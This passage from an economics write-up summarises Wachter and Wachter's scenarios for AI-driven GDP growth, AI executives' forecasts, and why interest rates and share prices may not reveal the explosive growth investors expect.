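| Scenario | Further jumps | Assumed chance | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5.4% | 8% |
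| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.7% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58.2% | 39% |

Only the first row comes from investment data. The Wachters assumed the 50 percent chance to represent maximum uncertainty about whether a jump will come, so the 25 percent chance of a singularity is not a market estimate. Their "singularity" is also modest compared with the claim. Its 58 percent increase, spread over the seven years from 2024 to 2030, is about 6.8 percent a year. If that continued on top of ordinary world growth, the world would match history's output in about 15 years.

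AI executives' forecasts are even higher. Wachter and Wachter quote Musk saying in May 2026 that the economy would probably double in five or six years, which means growth of 12 to 15 percent a year. In March he had forecast that it would grow tenfold in ten years. For both forecasts to be right, growth would have to average about 40 to 50 percent a year after the doubling.

They also estimate the output of Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which they treat as 300 million extra workers, each producing $175,000 a year, the average for people in cognitive jobs. That comes to $52 trillion a year, which would take about one more jump than their highest scenario allows. At that rate, these workers would need about 85 years to produce the $4,400 trillion that people have produced so far.

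All of this assumes that the five companies have judged their investments correctly. In the late 1990s, telephone companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers turned out to need, and AI companies could be making the same mistake. Each may also be spending as if it will win the whole market, which only one can do. When the Wachters repeat their calculation for each company as if it were the only one left, they get productivity gains ranging from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. These gains are still large, but if some of the companies fail, less of the equipment will be used and GDP will gain less. The estimates could also be too low if managers are too cautious, or if companies hold back investment to keep prices high.

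### Why prices could mislead

Investors could expect a great deal of growth from AI without pushing up interest rates much. In the Wachters' model, AI eventually dominates the economy, and there is a 4 percent chance each year of a boom that nearly doubles consumption. This adds almost four percentage points a year to expected growth. The safe interest rate rises by about two percentage points if people are only mildly averse to risk, but only from 3.6 to 4.2 percent if they are more cautious, with risk aversion of 3 on the usual scale.

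Because the boom might not come, cautious people want to own some safe bonds, which pay the same either way, in case they end up poorer than they had hoped. Their demand holds down the interest rate on those bonds. Shares do best in a boom, when people need the money least, so investors require a higher average return to hold them. That extra return rises by about three percentage points, so an economist who looked only at bonds would miss most of the effect.

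Faster growth also makes public debt easier to repay, so investors worry less about default and accept lower interest on government bonds. The Wachters estimate that this could offset 0.2 to 0.4 points of the rise in American interest rates.

Share prices are also hard to interpret. In May 2026, the 500 large American companies in the S&P 500 paid dividends worth about 1.06 percent of their share prices. The Wachters assume that investors want a real return of about 8 percent, so investors must expect the rest to come from dividend growth of about 7 percent a year. If the world economy grew that fast, it would take 18 years to produce as much as it has in all of human history.

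That 7 percent depends heavily on the assumed 8 percent return, which includes 5 points to compensate for the risk of owning shares. If investors required only 3 points, the implied growth would fall to about 4.6 percent. Companies also return a lot of money to shareholders by buying back shares, which makes dividends per share grow faster than total profits. The calculation therefore probably overstates the growth investors expect from the economy as a whole.

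Someone who thinks the bond market is wrong can bet against it, for example by borrowing at a fixed rate for 30 years. If enough people did this, interest rates would rise until they reflected those people's beliefs. But the bet could lose money for years before it paid off, and lenders may not wait. The winnings would also arrive just as everyone was becoming rich, when an extra dollar mattered least, and if AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to collect them. So even investors convinced that explosive growth is coming have only a weak reason to make the bets that would move bond prices to the level the theory implies.
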